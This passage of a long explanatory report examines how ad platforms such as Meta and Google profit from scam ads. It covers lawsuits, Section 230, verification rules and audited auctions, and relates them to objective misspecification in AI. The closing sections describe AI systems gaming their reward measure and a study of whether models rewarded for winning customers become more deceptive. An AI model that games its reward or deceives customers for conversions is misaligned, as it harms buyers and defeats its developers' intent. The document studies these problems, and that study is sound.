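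Google knew as early as 2003 that it was generally illegal for Canadian pharmacies to ship prescription drugs to the United States. It blocked pharmacies in other foreign countries from advertising to Americans but kept accepting ads from Canadian ones. It knew that many of them sold drugs on the basis of an online consultation, without a valid prescription. Google was on notice that many of these pharmacies charged extra, because people without a prescription would pay more. A higher margin makes a click worth more to the advertiser, so breaking the rules would have helped those pharmacies outbid others.

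Between 2003 and 2009, Google's customer support helped some of the pharmacies place and optimize their ads and make their websites more effective. In 2009, after it learned of the investigation, Google began requiring online pharmacies to be certified by a programme that did not accept Canadian pharmacies.

The evidence came partly from a fugitive who had advertised illegal drug sales through Google while hiding in Mexico. After his capture, he told investigators how he had used the ad system, and the government then set up undercover websites to advertise illegal drugs through it. In the agreement, Google acknowledged that it had improperly assisted the pharmacies and accepted responsibility. Google "tolerated" the ads when it decided to keep accepting them, and "sought" fairly describes its work to make some of them more effective.

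It is less certain how far up the company this knowledge went. Peter Neronha, the federal prosecutor who led the investigation, said that Google's co-founder Larry Page "knew what was going on", according to eWeek's *Google's Page Knew of Illegal Pharmacy Ads*. Google said only that, with hindsight, it obviously should not have allowed the ads. No court tested Neronha's statement, because the case ended in a non-prosecution agreement. The Justice Department's announcement does not mention Page.

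The government calculated the $500 million by adding Google's gross revenue from the ads to the pharmacies' gross revenue from American customers. Under the same rule, a platform that showed F's ad would forfeit the $12.00 F paid and the $24.00 F took from its victims, or $36.00 per thousand views. Showing F instead of shop A earns the platform only $2.40 more, so a one-in-15 chance of forfeiting $36.00 would cancel the gain. A penalty calculated this way always exceeds the revenue from the ads, so a company could not dismiss it as Meta's staff dismissed the expected settlement.

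### Three governments sue Meta

Rhode Island Attorney General Neronha sued Meta over scam ads on October 22, 2026. Rhode Island was the first state to do so, according to his office's *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*. He alleges that Meta "knowingly and intentionally" used its data about account holders to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond to scams. The state wants penalties, restitution for consumers, a court order and the surrender of Meta's gains. Meta called the suit "unfounded" and said it would fight it.

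The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025. The Virgin Islands Department of Licensing and Consumer Affairs' *Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta's decision to let fraud continue was "calculated and recorded" rather than negligent. Meta has asked the court to dismiss the case. Simon's *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement* (2026) reported that at the start of September 2026 the judge was considering whether the territory could keep demanding evidence from Meta while that request was pending.

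Santa Clara County's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026) opens by alleging it is "no accident" that Meta's platforms are involved in a third of US internet scams. The county also alleges that Meta rejected identity checks for all advertisers, partly to protect its income from a paid badge for verified businesses, which costs up to $349.99 a month. If the county proves this, it would be another case of a company withholding a protection to preserve revenue. Meta replied that the suit relies on reporting that "distorts our motives".

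These three suits are not three independent confirmations of what Meta knew. The Virgin Islands' lawyers took most of their claims about Meta's internal decisions on scam ads from Reuters, and Santa Clara's lawyers say they relied on their own investigation and public documents. The Virgin Islands' complaint also wrongly describes the $16 billion as projected profits from scams, when Meta's staff had projected revenue from scams and banned goods together.

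None of the three cases has gone to trial. Court-ordered disclosure could matter more to the question of intent than the complaints, because it could produce the full November 2024 document and the messages about it. Those would show whether Meta's leaders decided to wait for regulators.

### Why knowledge may not matter in court

Meta's main legal defence is Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This defence does not depend on Meta's intentions. Meta set it out in *Defendant's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in a class action in Washington, D.C. The plaintiff, the Consumer Federation of America, alleges that Meta misled Facebook users about their safety while profiting from scam ads.

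Under the test Meta cites, a court must dismiss a claim if the defendant runs an online service, someone else provided the harmful content, and the claim treats the defendant as the publisher of that content. Meta argues that fraudsters wrote the ads and that deciding which ads to remove is what a publisher does. It describes its advertising tools as neutral because honest and dishonest advertisers can use them in the same way. The auction is also neutral in that sense, since it applies the same formula to F and shop A.

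Meta argues that it would be protected even if it knew that particular ads were fraudulent. It relies on a 1997 ruling in which a federal appeals court warned that making services liable for content once they were notified of it would give them a reason to restrict speech and avoid policing themselves. If a complaint were enough to make Meta liable, a rival could get shop A's ad removed by reporting it. A platform might also decide that it was safer not to look for fraud.

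That is a serious argument for protecting services that host millions of strangers' posts. It is less persuasive for paid ads when the platform's own software has already rated the advertiser as a probable fraudster and charged it extra, because the platform then doesn't have to rely on anyone's complaint. But the courts Meta cites have held that notice alone does not remove the protection.

Plaintiffs therefore try to base their claims on what Meta itself did or said. The Virgin Islands' lawyers say they are suing over the design of Meta's products and its own deceptive statements, and are not treating Meta as the publisher of the ads. Meta answers that a court could judge its statements about fighting scams only by asking whether it removed enough of other people's ads. It also points out that it never promised perfect enforcement. Its terms give "no guarantees" that its products will always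 be safe, and it tells users that its review may miss violations.

Christopher Calise's case shows how narrow the remaining legal route can be. He paid about $49 for a car-engine assembly kit advertised on Facebook and never received it. A federal judge dismissed his suit under Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Class-Action Over Scam Ads*. In 2024 an appeals court let a contract claim proceed because he had alleged that Meta made an enforceable promise. It also described Meta's efforts to recruit and assist advertisers as neutral on their face.

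Whether Meta's terms contain such a promise is still disputed. In another appeal, Facebook users who lost money argue that Meta can keep scammers off the platform. Meta replied in September 2026 that its terms do not promise "the impossible task" of shielding every user from misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

### Rulings on investment and property scams

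Meta has done well in other recent cases, though not always because of Section 230. A federal judge in Baltimore ruled that Section 230 protected the company from a suit over fraudulent real-estate ads (Davis, *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*). A California judge dismissed two proposed class actions over ads for pump-and-dump schemes, in which fraudsters talk up an investment and then sell their own holdings to the victims. Investors had lost nearly $30 million. The judge relied on a federal securities law that bars such state-law claims, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

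Financial advisers whose faces appeared in fake investment ads have also sued Meta. Meta invoked Section 230 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*), and a judge later called its arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). Three more users sued in September 2026 over ads for fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes (MediaPost, 2026, *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams*).

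A dismissal under Section 230 doesn't settle whether Meta tolerated fraud. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would allow the claim. Meta accepted the Consumer Federation's allegations only for the purposes of its motion. If it wins, the court will have decided that Meta isn't liable even if they are true.

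Section 230 may apply differently to AI-written ads, because a service loses its protection for content that it helped to make unlawful. Meta stressed that the Consumer Federation did not accuse it of contributing to what made the ads deceptive. Santa Clara does accuse it of that, and cites the AI variants of Horwitz's ad. The outcome may depend on whether a court sees an invented "proven system" as the advertiser's claim or Meta's. The Google pharmacy case didn't raise this problem, because Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law.

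### Which decisions were unintended

F can win its first auction without anyone at the platform deciding that it should. The formula ranks F above shop A because F can pay more, and "without intent" accurately describes that result. If the software later estimates a 90% chance that F is fraudulent, F stays because people set the ban threshold at 95%. They may have chosen that threshold to protect honest advertisers, and a court or critic should judge it by how well it protects them.

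But if reviewers confirm the fraud and a manager takes no action against F, or the agency that supplied its account, in order to keep the revenue, the manager has knowingly chosen to let the fraud continue, even if they wish F were honest. The auction can select fraud without anyone intending it, but later decisions to leave that fraud alone can be deliberate.

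## What happens when the rules or the auction are changed?

Some governments no longer leave those decisions to the platforms. The simplest rule they have imposed is advertiser verification, which requires advertisers to pass an identity check before their ads run. Without it, most people can advertise on Meta's platforms with only a user account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate, so a fraudster whom Meta has banned can sign up again under a different name.

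### What an identity check changes

In the earlier example, a replacement account cost F $50, which F earned back after about 5,200 views of its ad. Verification raises that cost because F needs an identity the platform hasn't banned. If a verified account cost $500, F would need about 52,000 views to recover the money. If the platform caught F after 20,000 views, F would lose about $300 instead of making a profit of about $140.

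Verification therefore works best on a platform that also catches fraudsters quickly. Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that it is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". He is right that it isn't enough on its own, because it establishes who an advertiser is but not whether customers will receive their goods.

Verification can also help buyers directly if the platform publishes some of what it learns. If people can see that F's "local" shop is on another continent, and half of its would-be buyers change their minds, a click is worth only $0.54 to F, and shop A wins the auction at $0.60.

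The price of a new account depends on how easily F can borrow someone else's identity. Dekker found people renting out verified Google accounts, and Meta's consultants found advertisers in China using AI to forge documents. When Horwitz bought his test ads, resellers charged him $30 or less to set up each agency account, plus a commission. F would earn back $30 after 63 clicks. Verifying the agency does little good if the business behind the ad remains unknown. But Meta's system blocked Horwitz from showing his ads in Taiwan or Singapore, which require verification.

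Meta has checked the identity and address of political advertisers in the United States since 2018. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, expected the company to extend the checks to other advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta staff found that scams were easier to advertise on Meta than on Google, as one would expect if verification helps, but Google's other defences may also explain the difference. Even so, the fake ALDI shop bought the top slot in Google's search results.

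### Taiwan and Singapore

Taiwan passed a law in 2023 requiring platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta's response did not satisfy the regulators, and in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers. According to Meta's staff, the regulators threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profit in Taiwan, making it cheaper to leave the market than to disobey, and Meta complied.

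Before the change, about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. Just 1,900 fines would have cost as much. Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025, so the threat of fines probably had more effect than the fines themselves.

Estimates of the effect vary widely:

| Who measured it | What fell | Size of the fall |
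|---|---|---|
| Meta, in Taiwan and Singapore | Scam ads, immediately after verification | Up to 29% |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Investment scam ads | 96% |
| Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | Ads that impersonate someone | 94% |

Meta tried to isolate the effect of verification, whereas the ministry described what happened over about a year of stricter regulation. During that time Taiwan also scanned Meta's ads with its own AI system, opened a portal where citizens could report fraud, and worked with companies to detect scams. If the figures were otherwise comparable, verification would have cut 100 scam ads to 71, and everything else would have cut that to about four.

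The ministry's figures and Meta's are not fully comparable, because the ministry's cover two kinds of scam and Meta's cover scam ads in general. A fraudster who switched from fake celebrity endorsements to a fake shop would improve the ministry's numbers without cheating fewer people. If the ministry counts the ads that its own software finds, its total could also fall partly because fraudsters have learned to disguise their ads.

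The 29% figure is the better guide to the effect of verification alone, and it was the top of Meta's range. Another Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that compares totals, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising.

### Where the blocked ads go

Some of the fall in Taiwan came from fraud moving to other countries. Many fraudulent advertisers target several countries at once, and when verification blocked an ad in Taiwan, Meta's system showed it more often in the others. According to a Meta document from March 2025, the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the harm would move too.

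Suppose F has $1,000 to spend on ads in Taiwan and five other countries, and prices are the same everywhere. It buys about 83,000 views and finds 33 victims. If Taiwan blocks F, the platform spends the whole $1,000 in the other five countries. F no longer finds victims in Taiwan, but it still finds 33 worldwide, and the platform earns the same income from F.

This happens because F has a limited budget. A fraudster with unlimited money would already be buying every view it could win in the other countries, so losing Taiwan would leave it with fewer victims. Meta recouped much of the revenue it lost to verification, which suggests that many of the blocked advertisers had limited budgets.

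Meta's staff concluded that scams would just move elsewhere unless the company verified advertisers everywhere. A worldwide rule would stop fraudsters from avoiding verification by switching countries, but it would give them a stronger reason to rent or forge an identity. They could also switch to another company's platform. The American nonprofit Check My Ads argues that scam advertisers move from platform to platform because there is no standard check (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). The group supports a model bill that US states could adopt.

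Displacement also puts pressure on other governments. Briefing notes that staff prepared for Zuckerberg warned that countries receiving more of the fraud would probably crack down as well. Stone could not determine whether Zuckerberg received the notes.

### What universal verification would cost Meta

Meta's staff estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those that remained unverified could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%. Based on 2024 revenue, 4.8% is about $7.9 billion a year, slightly more than Meta was earning from higher-risk scam ads. The two amounts may not come from the same advertisers, because some honest businesses would also fail the check or not bother with it.

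Most unverified advertisers would apparently stay if Meta required verification. Verified sources supplied 55% of Meta's ad revenue in 2024, and even in the costliest case, Meta expected to keep roughly nine-tenths of the other 45%. By late 2025 the verified share had reached 70%, according to Stone, which should make it cheaper to verify the remaining advertisers.

A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. Shop A, which makes $2.40 per thousand views, would recover that after about 8,300 views. Someone who wants to advertise a single garage sale might give up. According to one internal document, the price was too high for Meta, but Stone said Meta turned the vendor down because the vendor's process took too long.

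Checking new advertisers first would probably help most. In 2022 Meta's staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or poor-quality products. According to Stone, the company regularly shuts such accounts down, sometimes on the day they open.

Meta could introduce verification in any country in less than six weeks, according to its documents. In November 2024 staff suggested announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly so that Meta could set its own timetable and definitions. They planned an announcement for the first half of 2025, then postponed it and later cancelled it, for reasons not given in the documents.

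Meta adopted what its documents call a "reactive only" stance. Its playbook advises staff to offer regulators a voluntary scheme a year before they expect a law, and to ask for time for the scheme to work. After six months, Meta would verify only "new and risky" advertisers. If a government still required verification for everyone, staff would seek an extension. Stone denied that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation.

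### Making the platform pay for users' losses

Verification tells a platform how to fight fraud. Liability leaves the method to the platform but makes it pay some of what victims lose. In the earlier ban-threshold example, the platform counted only its own losses, which were $2.40 for a wrongful ban and $0.60 for a missed fraudster. The table adds a share of the $24 that F's victims lose to the cost of a missed fraudster, then recalculates the threshold:

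| Share of losses the platform pays | Cost of a missed fraudster, per thousand views | Ban threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | 80% |
| 10% | $3.00 | 44% |
| 50% | $12.60 | 16% |
| 100% | $24.60 | 9% |

Liability also removes the platform's incentive to keep F and charge it more. With a penalty factor of 0.7, F pays $17.14. If the platform owes half of the victims' losses, it keeps $5.14, less than the $9.60 it would earn from shop A.

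Liability works best on the frauds that take the most from each victim, which are the ones price penalties work least well on. In Qurium's records, marketers received about $1,000 for each person who put money into an investment scam, so they had to spend less than that on ads per victim to make a profit. The average victim may have lost up to $10,000. A platform that owed a tenth of that amount would lose money on every victim, because the $1,000 it owed would be more than it earned from the ads.

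Liability has less effect if few victims claim. If they recovered only one dollar in 20 of their losses, the ban threshold in the example would be 57%. Too much liability can also hurt honest advertisers, because the platform would pay for missed fraud but not for the business that a wrongly banned shop loses. Counting everyone's losses except the fraudster's gave a threshold of 26%, which a platform would choose if it paid about a quarter of victims' losses. With full liability, it would ban anyone with at least a 9% chance of being a fraudster, and most advertisers near that threshold would be honest.

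Meta calculated that it could face costs of up to $9.3 billion if new rules in Europe and Britain made it liable for users' scam losses. Its highest estimate for the first-year cost of universal verification is similar, at $9.9 billion. Such rules would make verification much easier to justify, even though it would not remove all of the liability.

### Europe's rules at the end of 2026

The European Union is close to adopting a limited form of platform liability in its Payment Services Regulation. Banks would have to refund customers who were tricked by someone posing as the bank, if the customers report the fraud to the police and the bank (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A bank that lacks suitable protections against fraud would also be liable for its customers' losses. In certain cases, the platform where the fraud started would then have to reimburse the bank, according to the European Parliament's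 *Payment services deal*.

This arrangement partly solves the problem of victims who don't pursue a claim. Someone who has lost a few hundred euros is unlikely to sue Meta, but a bank with thousands of such customers has the records and lawyers to demand repayment. The platform's incentive will depend on when it has to pay. If it owed money only for ads that had already been reported, it would have little new reason to look for F during the two weeks before the first complaint.

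The refund for bank impersonation would not help F's victims, because F poses as a shop. Investment fraudsters would face a more direct obstacle. Large platforms and search engines could run ads for financial services in a member state only for companies authorized there, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation*. Unlike Bing's ban on technical-support ads, which removed honest firms along with fraudulent ones, this rule would let authorized firms continue advertising. A fraudster could still try to impersonate an authorized firm or disguise the ad as a news story.

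None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on October 29, 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved the rules on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Ecovis expects the rules to apply about 21 months after publication, which means September 2028 at the earliest (*RegRally Insights*, 2026).

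The Digital Services Act already applies, and in its preliminary findings of December 3, the European Commission suggested that Meta could verify advertisers, make it easy for users to report large numbers of scam ads, train human reviewers better and exchange warnings with banks. Meta can now examine the evidence and reply.

If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. That would be about $9.9 billion based on 2024 revenue, more than Meta earned from a year of higher-risk scam ads. Actual fines under the act have been far smaller, including €120 million for X and €200 million for Temu, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces 6% turnover fine as EU finds Instagram breach addictive design*. A fine of €200 million would equal about two weeks of that scam revenue. Liability, unlike a single fine, increases with each additional victim.

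### Audited auctions

Regulators can also change what fraudsters themselves expect to pay. In July 2026 Parker and colleagues proposed an auction in which the platform investigates ads after they run and penalizes advertisers for the harm their ads did. As before, *v* is what winning is worth to an advertiser and *e* is the ad's effect on everyone who isn't bidding, which is negative for a harmful ad.

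In one version, only winners face a penalty, R(e). An advertiser subtracts the penalty it expects from what winning is worth, and bids the rest:

bid = v − R(e)

If the penalty equals the harm, so that R(e) = −e, the bid becomes *v* + *e*. The highest bidder is then the advertiser whose ad does the most good overall. (An advertiser whose ad benefits other people would receive a reward instead of a penalty.)

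F values a thousand views at $21.60 and expects a penalty of $24.00. It would lose $2.40 even if the ad space were free, so it doesn't bid, and shop A wins. Charging F a hidden cost of $24 before the auction had the same result, but the platform had to know in advance that F was a fraudster. With a penalty, F takes the $24 into account itself because it knows it won't ship the goods, and the platform can wait to identify the fraud until the parcels have failed to arrive.

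It doesn't have to investigate every ad either. If it audits one in ten and multiplies the penalty by ten, to $240 per thousand views, F's expected loss stays the same.

In the other version, everyone who enters the auction may face a penalty, including the losers. The penalty doesn't depend on the bid, so it affects whether advertisers enter but not what they bid. Without a penalty, F would expect to make $9.60 per thousand views, so any expected penalty above that keeps it out.

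Parker and colleagues prove that an entry penalty should sometimes exclude even an advertiser whose ad does more good than harm, because that advertiser might outbid a better one. In their model with two types of advertiser, suppose that half are of the better type but the worse type bids more. With two bidders, the platform should exclude the worse type if its ad does less than two-thirds as much good as the better type's. With eight bidders, the threshold rises to 99.6%, because a better advertiser is almost certain to be present.

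### Collecting the penalty

The model assumes that advertisers pay their penalties, but F plans to disappear. To collect a penalty from F, the platform would need a verified identity that leads to someone who can pay, or a deposit before the ad runs. The paper draws on related proposals in which people stake money on the truth of what they promote.

A deposit can heavily burden honest advertisers. If F spends $1,000 on ads, its victims lose $2,000. With a one-in-ten chance of an audit, the deposit would have to be $20,000 to cover the penalty. The platform can't tell F from shop A in advance, so A would have to deposit the same amount, tying up $20,000 to make about $250 of profit from $1,000 of advertising. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that very large penalties may be impractical and may fall hardest on people with little money.

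Inaccurate audits can make things worse by driving out beneficial advertisers before harmful ones. In the paper's example, winning is worth 1 to a beneficial advertiser and 2 to a harmful one. The platform audits one winner in ten, and an audit penalizes the beneficial advertiser 40% of the time and the harmful one 50% of the time. The beneficial advertiser leaves if the penalty is above 25, but the harmful one stays until it exceeds 40.

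By the same calculation, an audit has to be more than 1.8 times as likely to penalize F as shop A, because F values the ad space 1.8 times as much. A test purchase should easily meet that standard, because only A's parcel arrives. An audit would have to be almost six times as likely to penalize the investment marketer who can pay $70 per thousand views as the honest shop, and investment fraud takes longer to prove.

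### A simulation with posts from X

Parker and colleagues tested their auctions on 11,853 posts from X, because they had no public data on both the value and the harm of real ads. They treated each like, reply, repost or click as worth $1 to the person who posted. They estimated harm from Community Notes, which X users attach to posts they consider misleading and other users rate for helpfulness. They converted the ratings into dollars using earlier research on what spam and targeted ads cost the people who see them.

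The researchers then simulated auctions between 8 or 16 posts and compared the results with and without audits. To estimate the benefit for a whole platform, they multiplied the gain per auction by 89,000, roughly the number of political ads that ran on Facebook each month in 2018:

| Assumed level of harm | Gain per auction, entry penalty | Gain per auction, winner's penalty | Platform total per month |
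|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $20 | $52 | $1.8 million to $4.6 million |
| About 3.6 times the baseline | $430 | $621 | $38 million to $55 million |

The paper puts the overall gain at roughly $1 million to $10 million a month from political ads on one platform, and describes the figure as illustrative, not a forecast. That range applies only to the baseline. Raising the assumed harm by a factor of 3.6 multiplies the gain by at least 12, so the result depends mainly on the level of harm, which nobody has measured well.

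The simulation also assumes that the platform has perfect information about each post's estimated harm and that audits are free. Most of the posts were not ads, and a post that users call misleading may not have cost anyone money. In a more direct test, a platform would buy from a random sample of its advertisers, penalize those that ship nothing, and count how many similar advertisers stop bidding.

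## What does this show about optimizing an incomplete objective?

Audits, liability and charges for hidden costs are all ways to put users' losses back into a calculation that left them out. AI researchers call the underlying problem objective misspecification, which means giving an optimizer a goal that leaves out something its designers or the public care about. In the ad auction, the ranking score stands in for the good that an ad does. This works fairly well for shop A, but F scores higher than A even though its ad does more harm than good.

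### Goodhart's law in the auction

Substitutes of this kind are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version in 1975, about monetary policy. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the real goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. The strong form is more likely when the gap is usually small but occasionally enormous. Advertising probably fits this pattern, since most ads exaggerate a little and a few investment scams take people's savings.

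*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which the link between a measure and a goal can fail. In the simplest, called regressional, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. Suppose 2% of advertisers are like F and outscore every honest rival. If the platform picked one advertiser at random, fraudsters would get 2% of the views. If it picks the highest scorer among ten random advertisers, they get 18%, because that is how often at least one of the ten is a fraudster. With 50 advertisers, they get 64%. In this example, fraudsters' share of views grows because the auction has more candidates, though no fraudster has changed its behaviour.

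In the extremal variant, a measure works in its ordinary range but fails at the extremes. The Bing records seem to fit this pattern, because only the biggest-spending fraudsters stood out by what they paid. A bid of 50 cents is little evidence of whether an advertiser is honest, but a bid of $30 for a click on a printer-support ad should have raised suspicion.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to track. Meta's staff came close to this when they deleted the scam ads that regulators' searches would find, although the deletions did remove some real scams.

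The adversarial variant involves another party with its own goals. One form is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Platforms charge less per click for ads that people click often, hoping to encourage useful ads, and F responds by advertising a fake discount.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that other agents can take advantage of a flaw in a measure by accident as well as on purpose, a distinction that is useful for ads. F can bid $1.08 a click because cheating is profitable, without knowing how the platform ranks ads. But to write a false claim in order to attract clicks, it has to understand at least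 that clicks are rewarded. Keeping the formula secret might therefore hinder the false claim, but it wouldn't affect the high bid.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage an incomplete objective can do. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine increases that objective as far as limited resources allow.

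The paper's first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. The best results under those rules are:

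| What the system maximizes | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue alone | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the researchers' simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, optimizing two of the four attributes raises total value at first. The total then levels off and falls below where it began. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the system was working.

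The second theorem goes further. Under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough makes the person worse off than any level one cares to name. Ad auctions meet those conditions only in part:

| Assumption | Ad auctions |
|---|---|
| Raising what counts eventually means sacrificing what doesn't | Partly true. F takes shop A's place, and victims' money pays for its bid. An honest ad can raise revenue without harming anyone. |
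| The omitted attributes can fall very low | True for a victim who loses a lifetime's savings. Total losses are limited by how much money people have and how many of them believe the ads. |
| The objective never changes | False. Google added long-term effects to its formula in 2011, and Meta introduced penalty bids in 2024. |
| The machine pushes its objective to the limit | False. The auction can choose only among ads that someone has submitted, and bans remove some of those. |

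NeurIPS's summary of the paper's peer reviews, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), includes a similar doubt about how well the result applies to real settings. For advertising, the theorems give good reason to expect harm to collect in whatever the score omits, but they don't show that the harm must grow without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to forbid the machine to change anything left out of its objective. On an ad platform, that would mean refusing any ad that leaves users poorer through deceit, which again requires knowing which ads those are. In the second, people watch the results and keep revising the objective, giving priority to whatever matters most at the time. In the model, this guarantees improvement if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. F breaks the second condition, because its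 ad can reach a million people in the two weeks before the first victim has a reason to complain.

### Three layers, one source of revenue

An ad platform optimizes at three levels, and each has its own omissions:

| Layer | What it raises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Bid times predicted response, adjusted for quality | Most of what happens after the click or sale |
| Learned delivery | Clicks, sign-ups or sales for the advertiser's money | Whether those results were good for the people who produced them |
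| Company targets | Revenue and growth | Users' losses that never return as lost business, fines or damages |

A correction to one layer of an ad system can fail because another layer hasn't changed. Taiwan's verification rule kept some fraudulent advertisers out of auctions there, but Meta's delivery system was still instructed to find results for advertisers' money, so it spent the excluded advertisers' budgets in other countries.

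Better delivery also makes correcting the auction more expensive for the platform. When it used average response rates, the platform earned about $9.60 less per thousand views with a penalty strong enough to remove F than with one just too weak. Among the most susceptible tenth of the audience, where F could pay far more and still profit, the difference was about $107, or 11 times as much.

A company that caps how much revenue it may lose to enforcement, as Meta's guardrail did, would therefore reach the cap sooner as its delivery software got better at finding victims. Its fraud team might have an excellent penalty formula but not be allowed to apply the full penalties.

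Changing the company's goals first would avoid this conflict. If the platform owed victims half their losses, its managers would have a financial reason to remove F and to stop the delivery system from targeting people like F's victims. They would still need evidence about what happened after each sale, which neither the auction nor the delivery system collects reliably.

### A mistake or an externality?

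An ad system that raises revenue may be doing exactly what its owner wants, whereas "misspecification" suggests that somebody made a mistake. On this view, the right description is an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people who have no say in it. F and the platform both gain from the sale of the ad space, and the victims bear the cost. Parker and colleagues describe harmful advertising as an externality, and in the model by Ichihashi and colleagues, the platform shows too many unpleasant ads without misjudging its own interests.

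One way to separate the two descriptions is to ask what a company that cared only about its own income would change once it understood the effects. In the earlier example, F's ad cost the platform $3 of future revenue per thousand views, and the platform would have earned $0.60 more by showing shop A. Its ranking formula was therefore wrong even if income was all that mattered to the company.

The company can correct that mistake by charging F for the hidden cost. F still wins, and its ad now earns the company more than shop A's would, even after the later loss. The formula now fully serves the company's interests, but F's victims still lose $24.00.

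Both descriptions are therefore correct, but they cover different parts of the harm. The $3 that returns to the platform is a specification problem that better measurement, such as Google's long-term experiments, can deal with. The victims' $24 is an externality, and better measurement alone gives the company no reason to count it. Someone outside the company has to make that harm costly to the company, through liability, fines or a rule such as compulsory verification.

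The evidence from Meta favours the externality description for the fraud that the company already knew about. Its staff had estimated the revenue from this fraud and compared it with the likely penalties. A more accurate estimate of users' losses would have been useful to them, but it would not have changed what Meta earned or owed.

From the public's point of view, though, the company's objective is incomplete. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) links badly specified AI goals to the economics of principals and agents, which studies how one party can get another to act on its behalf without being able to observe everything the other does. Ad platforms involve two such relationships. The company sets goals for its software, and the public sets limits on the company through the law.

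Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's goal to a contract. No contract covers every situation, so people rely on outside structure, such as law and culture, to fill the gaps. The researchers propose building AI that can draw on that structure as people do. A salesperson whose contract mentions only commission still knows that selling an empty box is fraud. The ad auction lacks that knowledge, so the platform's staff and the courts have to supply it.

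### Where the comparison with a cheating AI breaks down

AI researchers worry about systems that learn to manipulate the measure used to grade them, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls adversarial Goodhart. In the ad auction, the deception comes from F rather than from the ranking software, which selects F's false ad because it scores well.

An engineer could inspect every line of the ranking software and find no plan to cheat anyone, because the deception comes from fraudulent advertisers. A remedy has to deal with people who can be sued, charged more or kept out, but who also adapt, as successful fraudsters on Bing seem to have done. A filter that works well this year may catch less next year, even if the platform's own software never changes.

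The difference shrinks when the platform's AI writes the ads, as it did for Horwitz's get-rich-quick scheme. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), current and former Meta employees describe training a model called AdLlama to write ad text. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. An omission from the reward then matters as much as one from the ranking score.

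Other developers reward more than clicks. *RELATE* (2026) combines the quality and diversity of the text with the conversion rate, the share of people who do what the advertiser wants. Each of F's victims would count as a conversion. *Interactor* (2026) adds a check that the ad agrees with its landing page. The software that makes this check, along with one of the other quality ratings, agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of 200 examples. The check should discourage a model from inventing features for an honest shop's products, but it wouldn't stop F, whose landing page makes the same false claims as its ad.

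### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether a model rewarded for winning customers would become more deceptive. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and real descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon.

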